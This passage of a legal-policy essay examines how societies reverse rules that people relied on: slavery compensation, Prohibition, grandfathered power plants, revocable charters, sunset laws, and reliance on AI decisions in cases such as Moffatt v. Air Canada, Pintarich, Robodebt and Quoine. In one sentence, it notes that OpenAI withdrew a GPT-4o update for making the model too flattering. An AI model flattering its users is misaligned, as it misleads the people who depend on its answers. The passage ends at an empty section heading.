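The enslaved people got no money. They also bore part of the cost, because the act made most of them keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without pay, until 1838. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that the cash covered about half of the owners' losses and apprenticeship covered most of the rest.

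Compensating slave owners probably helped the abolition law pass. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the money as part of the compromise that secured abolition, and slave owners had many allies in Parliament. But a huge revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 and the electoral reform of 1832 were also pushing Parliament towards abolition, and nobody can check what would have happened if it had refused to pay. Apprenticeship, part of the same bargain, delayed real freedom by years.

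Compensating slaveholders would have cost far more in the United States. The economist Claudia Goldin put the market value of the country's four million enslaved people in 1860 at about $2.7 billion, more than 40 times what the federal government spent that year. A requirement to pay the full amount at once would have almost ruled out abolition.

Abraham Lincoln tried to end slavery by paying owners where he could. In late 1861 he drafted a plan to pay Delaware, which had fewer than 1,800 enslaved people, about $400 for each. Its supporters lacked the votes even to introduce it in the state legislature. In April 1862 Congress freed about 3,000 people in Washington, DC, and offered loyal owners up to $300 for each, but that summer most congressmen from the border slave states rejected a broader offer. Slavery ended nationally in 1865 without compensation, after a civil war, and the Fourteenth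 Amendment then prohibited compensating former owners.

Compensation can't win over opponents who want to keep the rule itself. In Delaware, the sum needed to compensate slaveholders was small, and someone else would have paid it. The slaveholders' allies refused anyway, presumably because they were defending a racial order as well as an investment.

The compensation for abolishing slavery also went to the wrong people. Compensation is based on entitlements under the old rule, and under that rule the owners had property and the people they enslaved had nothing. So a mistake about whose interests count can also determine who gets paid when a society corrects it. This is a serious problem for any interim norm about moral status, including one that AI systems carry out.

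### Closing breweries for free

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when brewing was legal there. In 1880 the state's voters banned making and selling alcohol except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. The property had been worth about $10,000 as a brewery and was worth at most $2,500 for any other use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that a state doesn't take property by banning uses of it that harm public health, safety or morals.

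National Prohibition took effect in January 1920. The Eighteenth Amendment gave brewers and distillers a year's notice but no compensation. The federal government had also relied on the trade, since alcohol taxes supplied roughly a third of its revenue before the income tax arrived in 1913. Neither the industry's reliance on legal alcohol nor the government's reliance on the taxes prevented the ban. The country repealed the amendment in 1933.

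So a government can end a large, lawful industry without compensating its owners, at least when courts accept that the industry does harm. It is harder to say whether compensation would have brought prohibition sooner. Brewers fought it for decades, and an offer of payment might have weakened their opposition or turned taxpayers against prohibition. Abolition and prohibition also both passed, so a fair test would include reforms that failed because the people who stood to lose were too expensive to compensate or too powerful to ignore, and historians remember fewer of those.

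### Old power plants

The Clean Air Act's exemption for older power plants, which Shavell criticised, allows a better test because economists can compare many plants under different rules. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue used data on 44 private American utilities from 1969 to 1983. They found that utilities kept their old equipment longer where regulation was stricter. They estimated that regulation had added about three years to the equipment's average age, but they found no significant effect on emissions.

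An old plant could lose its exemption by making a major modification. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone studied how this rule affected factories in New York State in the 1980s. It seemed to discourage owners from modifying their plants, but they found little sign that it kept dirty plants from closing. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found that when the federal government began enforcing the rule more aggressively in 1999, the power plants most at risk cut their capital spending, but there was no clear change in emissions. More recently, Sylwia Bialek, Jack Gregory and Richard Revesz found that exempt coal boilers ran more, polluted more and were more likely to stay open than boilers that had to meet the newer standards.

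The exemption probably kept some power plants running longer, but the size of the effect is uncertain because old and new plants differ in many other ways. Growth in electricity demand also slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, which gave utilities less reason to replace old plants. The evidence that the rule discouraged upgrades is more consistent, and it supports the worry that companies may avoid fixing a flawed hiring tool to keep their exemption from the EU's AI Act.

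Congress got around the exemption in 1990 by capping sulphur dioxide from power plants, including old ones, and letting their owners trade permits to pollute. It gave away most of the permits, so owners got something valuable in return for accepting the new limits. Reform was possible but took 20 years. An exemption is tempting for a legislature because it doesn't appear in any budget. Britain's £20 million was a visible sum that Parliament had to vote for, whereas the exemption harmed the health of people who lived downwind of the old plants.

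### Rules that nobody made

Regulatory chill is the hardest of these effects to measure, because a government that drops an idea early may leave no trace of it. Researchers have tried several ways of inferring whether chill has occurred.

One way to test whether the threat of treaty claims deters regulation is to look for a government that announces a rule and then delays it. In February 2013 New Zealand said it would require plain packaging for cigarettes, but would first wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's similar law. Philip Morris lost its investment treaty claim against Australia in December 2015, and New Zealand passed its own law the following September. The threat of a similar claim seems to have delayed the law by about three and a half years. But several countries had also challenged Australia's law at the World Trade Organization, so investment treaties may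 not explain the whole delay.

The political scientist Carolina Moehlecke compared tobacco rules across many countries and found that investment disputes can discourage governments from regulating, but that the effect is limited. Her comparison is better evidence than a single anecdote, though countries that hesitate over tobacco rules may also have weaker health ministries or stronger tobacco lobbies, which could explain their hesitation.

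Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott interviewed about 50 people, mostly current and former officials in the Canadian province of Ontario, and found that ministries had changed how they vet proposals to take account of trade and investment claims. Christine Côté, who studied health, safety and environmental regulation in several countries, found little evidence that the threat of such claims deterred regulation, and many regulators she heard from knew little about investment treaties. Both findings can be right, because if government lawyers screen out risky proposals early, the officials who write the rules may never learn why some options weren't available.

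Krzysztof Pelc studied investors' legal claims and found that they increasingly sue democracies over regulation rather than outright seizure, and that they seldom win these cases. He suggests that some of them sue mainly to deter governments from adopting other rules. That would explain the pattern, but so would overconfident investors and unclear treaties.

Sceptics also point out that Australia and Uruguay went ahead with their tobacco rules, and that a minister who never wanted a rule can use the threat of a lawsuit as an excuse to drop it. A dropped rule may also have been unlawful anyway, as Hill County's moratorium may have been. These are good reasons not to count every withdrawn rule as chill, but they don't show that chill is rare. Governments that fight, as Australia and Uruguay fought Philip Morris, are easier to notice than those that back down, and Uruguay had help with its legal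 costs from the American philanthropist Michael Bloomberg.

### Telling a price from a bar

The evidence suggests that protecting reliance usually delays reversal rather than preventing it. The delay was about three years for New Zealand's cigarette packs, 20 for the power plants and 26 for the sales tax exemption. But someone eventually changed the rule in all of these cases, so they don't show how many rules never changed. A delay can also do terrible harm to the people waiting, as apprenticeship did.

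Whether the price of reversing a rule prevents reversal seems to depend mostly on who has to pay and how much money they have. Britain could borrow £20 million. The United States in 1860 couldn't have raised $2.7 billion in any ordinary way, and a rural county may find even one lawsuit too expensive. A rule that hurts only people outside the old system of rights can also cost little to keep, however much harm it does.

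To separate the two effects, researchers would need a record of the rules that governments considered and dropped, with the expected compensation, the size of the budget and the reasons officials gave at the time. They could then look for cases in which the cost changed but the policy didn't. North Carolina changed the cost in 2026 with a law that makes local governments pay a challenger's legal fees if they violate vested rights. If its counties now adopt fewer moratoria than similar counties elsewhere, cost is probably deterring them. A fund that covered small counties' legal costs would allow a further test. The moratoria would come back if those counties had only been unable to afford the costs, but not if something other than money was holding them back, as it did in Delaware.

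Useful data on courts would cover every case in which a majority thought a precedent was wrong, whether or not the court overruled it, with an independent estimate of who had relied on the precedent and what they stood to lose. Even this data would have gaps, because justices don't always admit that they think a precedent is wrong when they decide to keep it.

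## Whether declaring a rule provisional keeps it revisable

A government that doesn't want to pay compensation when it changes a rule can warn people from the start that the rule may change. The council did this by making its permission provisional and promising a review. Such a warning often weakens claims for compensation, as it did for the pesticide companies that handed over trade secrets after Congress had stopped promising confidentiality. But the warning doesn't bind everyone who comes to depend on the rule, and officials who keep the power to change a rule often don't use it.

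### Charters that a state can rewrite

Joseph Story agreed with the *Dartmouth College* decision but suggested how states could keep control of their charters. If a legislature granted a charter and reserved the power to amend it, that power would be a term of the contract, so using it wouldn't break the contract. In 1831 Massachusetts took his advice and made all its future charters subject to amendment or repeal "at the pleasure of the legislature".

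Courts let states use the power harshly. South Carolina had exempted a railway from tax for as long as its charter lasted. In *Tomlinson v. Jessup* (1872), the Supreme Court let the state tax the railway anyway, because an earlier law had reserved the power to change charters. In *Miller v. State*, private investors in a New York railway had expected to elect nine directors to the city's four. The legislature later gave the city seven and left the investors six, and the Supreme Court upheld that too.

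Massachusetts went furthest. In 1867 it chartered the Marginal Freight Railroad Company to run freight cars through Boston's streets, and in 1872 it repealed the charter and gave the route to a rival. In *Greenwood v. Freight Company* (1881), the Supreme Court held that the legislature could repeal the charter without giving a reason. The company could no longer run its cars, but it kept its horses, its stables and the debts people owed it. The rival had to pay for any track it took.

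The Supreme Court described the limits of this power in the *Sinking Fund Cases* (1879). The Union Pacific railway was paying dividends while saving nothing towards roughly $80 million of debt that would fall due within twenty years. Congress had reserved the right to amend the company's charter, and it now ordered the company to set money aside. The Court allowed this because the order governed how the company would run its affairs in future. But it said Congress couldn't take back land it had given the company or cancel contracts already made.

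Other people's contracts get even more protection. California's constitution once made company directors liable to creditors for money that the company's officers embezzled. It also reserved a power to change corporate law, and voters repealed the liability while a creditor was suing a director. The state's highest court thought the creditor had always known the liability might be repealed. In *Coombes v. Getz* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and let the claim proceed. Justice Cardozo dissented, arguing that the liability came from the law and not from any real agreement with the director.

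A company that accepts a revocable charter can't complain when it loses the charter, but its creditors may keep their rights even though they too could have read the clause that made it revocable. This seriously limits what declaring a rule provisional can achieve, because many of the people who stand to lose when the rule changes will be lenders, landlords and staff who never dealt with the government.

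States are now testing this power on corporate election spending. In November 2026 Montana's voters approved an initiative that takes away corporations' power to spend money on elections, and Hawaii had passed a similar law in May (Skinner 2026, *States Chart Path to Make Supreme Court’s Citizens United Ruling Obsolete*). Supporters argue that the state is only redefining what a corporation can do, "before any rights are vested in anyone or anything" (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Transparent Election Initiative*, 2025). Opponents filed a free speech lawsuit in Montana on election night, and a state's reserved power to change a contract doesn't obviously exempt it from the rest of the Constitution.

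### Permits that run out

A permit's terms can limit what its holder acquires. If the joiner's permit lasts ten years, she has no permit left for the council to take away in year eleven. If the council can revoke it at any time, she never had a right to next year's business, although she still owns the building. Massachusetts at first treated a fixed term as a bargain with the company. Under its 1831 law, the legislature could repeal a perpetual charter at will, but could repeal one with an end date only if the company had misbehaved.

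American ranchers have grazed cattle on federal land since 1934 under permits that last up to ten years and, by statute, create no right or title in the land. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government took part of an Arizona ranch that was worth more because its owners held such permits. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government didn't have to pay for the extra value. But the statute's disclaimer didn't stop people from counting on renewal. Buyers still paid more for ranches with permits, and banks lent against them.

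People who hold a temporary right and expect its renewal may secure it through politics. American broadcasting licences originally lasted three years at most and, by law, gave no ownership of the airwaves. In 1969 the Federal Communications Commission refused to renew a Boston television station's licence and gave the channel to a rival. This alarmed other stations, which lobbied for protection. The commission began to favour incumbents with good records, and in 1996 Congress told it to renew the licence of any station that had served the public and broken no important rules, without considering whether a rival would do better. Licences still expire, but a station that meets these conditions can now expect to keep its channel.

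Officials can also create a claim through what they say and do. Robert Sindermann taught at a Texas public college for four years on one-year contracts. The college had no formal tenure, but it wrote in its handbook that it wanted teachers to feel they had tenure. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that if he could prove a shared understanding that teachers had tenure in practice, the college owed him a hearing before letting him go. Private land law can go further. In a 1906 California case, a landowner let his neighbours dig an irrigation ditch across his property and then tried to withdraw permission. The court held that he could no longer withdraw it because they had spent more than $7,000 on the ditch.

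### Laws with an end date

A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to find the votes, whereas normally its opponents do. This should help people who want to revise a provisional rule, but legislators renew many temporary laws. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an end date. Congress later made 14 of them permanent and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Since 1977, Texas has conducted more than 500 sunset reviews of its state agencies, abolishing roughly 40 agencies outright and merging or moving about 50 more.

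American tax law shows that an end date may not make a provision temporary. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981, set it to expire in 1985, and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. Legislators have a reason to call a tax cut temporary even when they don't expect it to end, because official estimates then leave out the cost of later years. Congress gave end dates to most of the income tax cuts of 2001 and to the cuts for individuals in 2017, and later made most of both permanent.

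The law professor Rebecca Kysar argues that sunset clauses in tax law make lobbying worse. Each expiry gives organised beneficiaries another chance to bargain, and gives legislators another chance to ask them for campaign donations. The people who pay for the tax break rarely take part. Her argument fits the research credit well. But a permanent credit would have been safer for the companies that claimed it, because they wouldn't have needed to win 16 more votes. Each expiry also gave opponents a chance to fight the credit, but they were too weak or too uninterested to use it.

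A temporary law can easily end when its opponents are organised. The US federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years, and Congress hasn't restored it. One well-known case can't show how often temporary laws are renewed, but it suggests that an end date helps whichever side is better organised when the law comes up for renewal. That is a concern for anyone who favours an interim norm that protects animals or future people.

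### Rulings that govern only the future

Courts can limit the disruption of changing a rule through prospective overruling, in which a court announces a new rule but applies it only to later events. In *Great Northern Railway v. Sunburst* (1932), the Supreme Court held that state courts may do this.

In the 1960s, federal judges began refusing to apply some new rulings to past cases. The Supreme Court had recently barred state courts from using illegally seized evidence, and prisoners whose convictions were already final wanted the benefit of the new rule. The justices refused after weighing the rule's purpose, reliance on the old rule and the effect of reopening old cases. In 1971 they extended the practice to civil cases, telling judges to consider whether the ruling was really new, whether applying it to the past would serve its purpose, and how much hardship that would cause.

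Mistakes are easier to correct when a ruling applies only to the future. If a court strikes down a tax this way, the state loses next year's revenue but doesn't have to refund the last ten years'. Rhodes's *Loving Retroactivity* cites scholars who worry that judges will leave bad precedents alone if every change has to apply retroactively.

The Supreme Court turned against the practice in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because it treated people unequally. The defendant whose case produced a new rule could go free while others with the same complaint stayed in prison. If the Court denied the benefit to that defendant too, people would have little reason to challenge a bad rule. Justice Scalia also thought the Constitution gave judges no power to make law only for the future. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the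 parties before it, the rule governs every case still open. States had estimated that they might have to refund $1.8 billion in taxes.

Beswick, in *Retroactive Adjudication*, thinks the Court was right to drop the practice. He argues that judges decide disputes about past events and can't sensibly do so by applying law they now think is wrong. He also thinks people get more warning than they admit. By the time a challenge reaches the highest court, lawyers have disputed the old rule in public for years, so nobody should treat it as settled. For the hard cases, he recommends an older doctrine called laches, which lets a court limit relief for people who waited too long to sue. After *Janus*, for example, if workers sued only after the ruling, a court could have let them recover only their most recent union fees.

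His point about warning is a good one for a union or a tax department that employs lawyers. It is weaker for people who never hear about the lawsuit, and it doesn't apply to reliance that built up before anyone sued. Laches also wouldn't help a union whose members had all sued promptly. Federal appeals courts let unions keep the fees because the unions had collected them in good faith under the law at the time.

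A legislature can also limit the damage. Online retailers warned the Supreme Court that ending the sales tax exemption would expose them to years of back taxes, but Beswick cites a finding that states didn't seem to be collecting them. Rhodes would have judges signal a change and make it in stages, so that people can adjust before the old rule ends. This is fairer than a sudden reversal, but people harmed by the old rule have to wait longer.

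### What a short permit costs the joiner

Warnings have a drawback even when they work, because people invest less under a rule they expect to lose. Masur and Nash cite work arguing that this can hold back useful projects, and that a government may have to pay more for a tax incentive that people don't trust to last.

Suppose the joiner can build a solid workshop for $100,000. It would earn her $15,000 a year, and she couldn't sell it for any other use. Or she can put up a smaller, prefabricated one for $60,000, which would earn $10,000 a year and which she could sell at any time for $45,000. The interest rate is 8 percent. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that the council will withdraw the revocable permit.

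| Permit | Her expected gain, solid workshop | Her expected gain, prefabricated workshop | Cost of compensating her fully after three years for the one she would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | $87,500 | $65,000 | $187,500 |
| Ten years | $700 | $27,900 | $33,300 |
| Revocable | −$25,000 | $15,000 | Nothing owed |

The revocable permit lets the council change its mind freely, but the joiner gains much less and the street gets a smaller workshop. The ten-year permit is a reasonable compromise if the council could tolerate the noise until the permit expires. If the noise might become unbearable, the council would need a way to end the permit sooner.

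The council could keep the permit revocable and promise to refund whatever she couldn't recover by selling. But then she would build the solid workshop again, because her expected gain from it would rise to about $30,600, compared with $23,300 for the prefabricated one. If the council caps the refund at $15,000, she will choose the prefabricated workshop, and the council will never owe more than that.

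When people are unsure about their values, some underinvestment is welcome because it leaves less to undo. But underinvestment in homes and hospitals would be bad, because people need them whatever they later decide.

### Terms for an interim norm that AI applies

An AI system could apply an interim norm to thousands of people before anyone reviewed it. The older cases suggest what terms such a norm should include.

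Lenders and suppliers need to know that a rule is provisional, as does the company that receives a permit under it. Each decision could state when the rule ends and which parts are open to change, and a public register would let a bank check this before lending. An AI system could easily add this statement to each decision, though people may soon stop reading it. Officials would also have to avoid suggesting that renewal is a formality.

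The norm needs an end date, and nothing granted under it should last much longer than the norm does. Otherwise, a lease granted under a one-year norm could run for twenty years. Property rights for AI systems would have to be an exception on Salib and Goldstein's theory. Renewal should require a new vote and a review by people who don't benefit from the norm. The drafters also have to decide what the AI system will do if the norm expires before a replacement is agreed. If a company trains the norm into a model it can't alter after delivery, as with the Claude models at the Defense Department, the model may keep applying the norm after it legally ends. It would be safer to keep the norm in instructions that the operator can replace.

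The joiner's figures support a capped refund when the norm is withdrawn, covering money that people spent after an official approval and can't recover, but not lost profits. Masur and Nash suggest that a legislature should decide whether to give any relief and an independent agency should decide who gets it and in what form, which would leave less room for lobbying. The operator would need records of which decisions depended on the norm. People whose interests the norm wrongly left out should also have a claim. Otherwise the money will go only to those who benefited from the norm, as it did when Britain abolished slavery and compensated slave owners but not the people they had enslaved.

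In work on AI, MacAskill has proposed a one-year constitution, Rost an expiry date for personhood bans, and Forethought a cap on what people can sign away. The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision for a limited time.

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, prefers few special rules for AI. He argues that early statutes can lock in early designs and protect large companies from competition, and that courts can handle most new problems with the general law of contract, fraud and injury. He also warns that agencies stop updating their rules when the procedure becomes too burdensome, so an interim norm needs both an end date and a quick way to revise it. But the law of fraud doesn't determine how an AI system should weigh a valley's wildlife against a mine, and if no public body decides that, the company that trains the system will.

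## Whether people who act on an AI system's decisions gain protected rights

Suppose the council lets an AI system decide who gets a workshop permit. The system weighs noise against livelihoods, using provisional weights set by the council. A glassblower gets a permit and spends her savings on a furnace. Six months later, the council concludes that the weights gave quiet too little importance. Whether she has a protected right to keep the permit depends on who deployed the system, whether its decision was legally effective, whether she acted on that decision, and whether a court would treat her reliance as legitimate.

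No court seems to have decided a case like hers. The nearest rulings involve a pension form, a tax letter, a welfare formula, a chatbot and a trading program, and most of these were much simpler than today's AI. Applying the rulings to an AI system that weighs people's interests is extrapolation.

### Wrong answers from governments and companies

Charles Richmond, a former US Navy welder, asked Navy staff how much he could earn driving a school bus without losing his disability pension. They gave him an out-of-date form. He relied on it to take extra work and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay, because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided, and staff can't change a statute by misstating it. The Court left open whether bad advice could ever bind the government, but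 noted that it had reversed every ruling it had reviewed that held the government to such advice.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer won compensation after relying on a chatbot's wrong advice. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

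The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it applies ordinary negligence law, so a company that lets an AI system answer its customers should expect similar results elsewhere. If a US federal agency's chatbot had given Richmond the same wrong answer as the form, he would presumably still have lost.

There is good reason to treat the government differently. If bad advice could bind it, a careless or corrupt official could spend money that Congress had refused to spend, and agencies might respond by giving less advice. But the rule puts the loss on whoever is least able to spot the mistake. A clerk with an old form may mislead a few dozen people, whereas a chatbot could mislead everyone who asks the same question that month. Misleading more people strengthens the case for compensation and makes it much more expensive.

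### When an agency changes its mind

In Richmond's case, a statute contradicted the advice. The glassblower's permit was lawful when she got it, so *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) is a closer comparison. In 2012 the department started a programme called DACA, which let people brought to the United States as children apply for protection from deportation and permission to work, for two years at a time. About 700,000 people had this protection when the department decided to end the programme in 2017.

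The Supreme Court set that decision aside by five votes to four, partly because the department hadn't considered what people had done in reliance on DACA, such as starting degrees and careers or buying homes. The government pointed out that the original memo had said it created no substantive rights, and that each grant lasted only two years. Chief Justice Roberts answered that these limits might reduce the weight of people's reliance but didn't excuse the department from considering it. The department therefore had to reconsider properly, though Roberts added that it could still decide that other interests mattered more.

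In the e-cigarette case, *Wages and White Lion* (2025), the US Supreme Court narrowly interpreted this duty to consider reliance. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes Justice Alito's statement that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion doesn't count as reliance.

This seems to conflict with *Regents*, since DACA was itself largely a policy of not enforcing the law. The likeliest distinction is that each DACA recipient had applied for and received an individual grant, while a company guessing at future enforcement has received none. If so, and if the same rule applied to the council, it would have to consider the glassblower's furnace before changing course, but not the furnace of a neighbour who had studied a thousand of the system's decisions and correctly predicted that he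 would get a permit too. AI systems may make such predictions easy, particularly if applicants can run the same model at home, so many people could come to rely on predictions that courts would disregard.

A court may refuse to count a person's reliance even if she has a permit, as the Supreme Court refused to count Congress's reliance in *Slaughter*. A clear warning that the weights were provisional would also weaken her case.

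### A letter that nobody decided to send

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) records that his accountant asked the office to waive the interest, and that Pintarich told the official handling the request to put their agreement in writing so he could take it to his bank. The official typed some details into a computer template and didn't read the resulting letter before it went out. The letter stated that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this figure as including interest.

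The bank lent Pintarich the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office later demanded another A$344,604.90.

All three appeal judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that this payment would settle the whole debt, but two of them still ruled against Pintarich. In their view, making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The official had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups were unlikely to happen often.

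Justice Duncan Kerr, dissenting, doubted that such cases would stay rare. He thought the expectation that a human mind lies behind every decision was quickly going out of date, and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the official's conduct was part of the agency's normal practice and whether outsiders would see the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking, which nobody would let the official disown. He also noted that the bank might have lent money because of the letter.

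Kerr's test seems better for people who have to rely on official letters, because they can read a letter but can't see what the official was thinking. The tax office had one decent point about legitimacy. Three days after the letter, it issued a routine statement showing the full balance with interest still growing, which might have made a careful person ask questions.

Pintarich might have had a better claim in contract, or under estoppel, the rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement another person has acted on. Kerr thought these arguments had potential merit, but Pintarich raised them only on appeal, which was too late. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

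*Pintarich* concerned a person using a template, and the majority accepted that its account of what counts as a decision might not suit every kind of dispute. If a court applied that account to an AI system working alone, nothing the system granted would count as a decision. The glassblower would have no permit to rely on, and an applicant the system turned down might have no refusal to appeal.

### Making the computer's decision count

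Legislatures can close this gap by declaring that a computer's decision is an official's decision. By 2024 Australian statutes contained 46 provisions of roughly this kind, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026). The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells government departments that an automated system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision, and that the law must identify by title the human official who is ultimately responsible. The note lists granting a licence as a typical decision that calls for judgement.

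In August 2026 Australia extended the approach to decisions of that sort through the Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), which changes the scheme that pays for disability support. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which describes the bill as it stood in July, explains that the agency's chief executive can have computer programs make decisions that involve discretion, evaluation or even "a state of mind being formed". The law would treat the result for all purposes as the chief executive's own action. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's later amendments, none of which concerns automation.

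Under this law, a person in Pintarich's position could answer the argument that nobody had made up their mind. But the law allows only fairly rigid programs. For any decision involving judgement, the chief executive must first write out which circumstances lead to which result, and those circumstances must be objective enough for a computer to identify. The memorandum gives the example of automatically approving a cheap item of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Anything outside the written rules goes to a human. An AI model that weighed each applicant's interests afresh wouldn't meet these requirements, so in practice the chief executive would still be making the value choices.

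The chief executive can also replace a computer's decision that isn't "correct or preferable". Brennan and colleagues object that the chief executive must do this personally, so ordinary staff can't fix even an obvious mistake. It is not yet clear how courts would treat someone who had already ordered a wheelchair because of the original decision.

They would generally keep discretion out of automated systems, except where using it clearly benefits the person concerned. That exception seems humane, but it can lead people to rely on mistaken grants. People appeal when a system wrongly refuses them, which brings those mistakes to light, but hardly anyone appeals a grant that is too generous. The agency may discover those mistakes only after an audit, by which time people have spent the money.

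### Robodebt

An automated system can also make mistakes in the government's favour. Between 2015 and 2019 Australia used a scheme, now known as Robodebt, that spread a welfare recipient's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six and truthfully reported no income, the system would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and issue a demand for her to repay benefits. The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout to victims of illegal debt* (2025) reports that an official inquiry found the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

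Reuters puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion, but the government's cash payments are smaller. The Conversation reports that in the first settlement the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest. Under the second, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026, it will pay A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The two settlements total up to about A$1.41 billion.

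The other A$1 billion is probably money the government demanded but never collected. In 2021 a judge put the total it had unlawfully claimed at about A$1.76 billion, roughly A$1 billion more than it took. However, RNZ (2025) gives A$400 million for the uncollected demands, which would bring the total to only about A$1.8 billion.

People who had paid these debts didn't have to show they had relied on anything, because the government had no right to the money. Pintarich lost for a related reason, since his letter had no legal effect either and he still owed the interest. When an automated output has no legal force, the law is mostly meant to restore what people were entitled to before. This helps someone the system overcharged, but it hurts someone who borrowed money because the output seemed to excuse him from paying what he owed.

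Undoing Robodebt has also been slow. Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the second settlement, expects to start making payments based on individual assessments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia. That is more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### Trades that an exchange couldn't take back

People who deal with a private company's system usually have a contract, so they may not need to prove reliance. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. The firm's programmer had set it to ask for 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, if it couldn't find enough market prices. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some critical systems, and the other offers on its exchange ran out. B2C2's program then sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, at roughly 250 times the market rate, according to Asia Law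 Network. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back.

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held, by four to one, that Quoine had broken its contract. Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. Since a program doesn't know anything, the majority looked at what its programmer knew, from when he wrote the code until the trades took place (WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*). He hadn't set the price to exploit someone else's error, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance dissented, and would have let Quoine undo trades that any reasonable trader would immediately have recognised as a fundamental mistake.

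B2C2 didn't get its bitcoin back. The trial judge refused to order its return because the price had risen so much, and a majority of the Court of Appeal rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held the coins on trust for it (Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020)). So the reversal effectively stood, but Quoine had to pay damages, much as the US government did in *Winstar*.

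The ruling concerns deterministic programs, which always do the same thing with the same inputs. Somebody had typed in the figure of 10 bitcoin, so it made sense to ask what he was thinking. When a trained AI model sets the price, nobody may have chosen it or even expected it. No court is bound to take a particular approach in that case, but one might look at what the company running the model knew while the model was trading, or might prefer Mance's approach, which doesn't depend on finding the right programmer.

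Mistakes on a blockchain, the shared record on which cryptocurrencies run, can sometimes be undone without a court. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by computer code, and diverted about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued in a message that the code was the contract and had allowed the withdrawal. In July most of the people running the Ethereum network switched to new software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Others refused because they thought nobody should rewrite the record, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic.

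The fork was a collective decision by the network's users and had no legal authority. It was possible partly because the fund's code stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. If the attacker had already sold the ether, reversing the theft would have meant taking it from people who had paid for it. An AI system that transfers property could include a similar waiting period, so that people have time to catch a mistake before anyone relies on it.

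### Depending on a model's behaviour

Some people rely heavily on an AI system that never grants them anything. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others treated it as a friend. After an outcry, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had so many users that this was hundreds of thousands of people.

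These users did rely on the model, but that gave them no right to it. A subscription buys access to a service that OpenAI can change, so they were in much the same position as Oscar Chinn, who lost his customers on the Congo but had no right to keep them. A right to keep a particular model would also be expensive to honour and could prevent improvements. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

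A business could protect itself by negotiating a contract that guaranteed a particular version for two years. Altman's remark about notice is a more doubtful source of protection. American courts sometimes enforce a promise because someone reasonably acted on it, but a user would have to show that the remark was definite enough, that two weeks' notice fell short of it, and that the short notice caused a loss.

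### The bill for 10,000 licences a year

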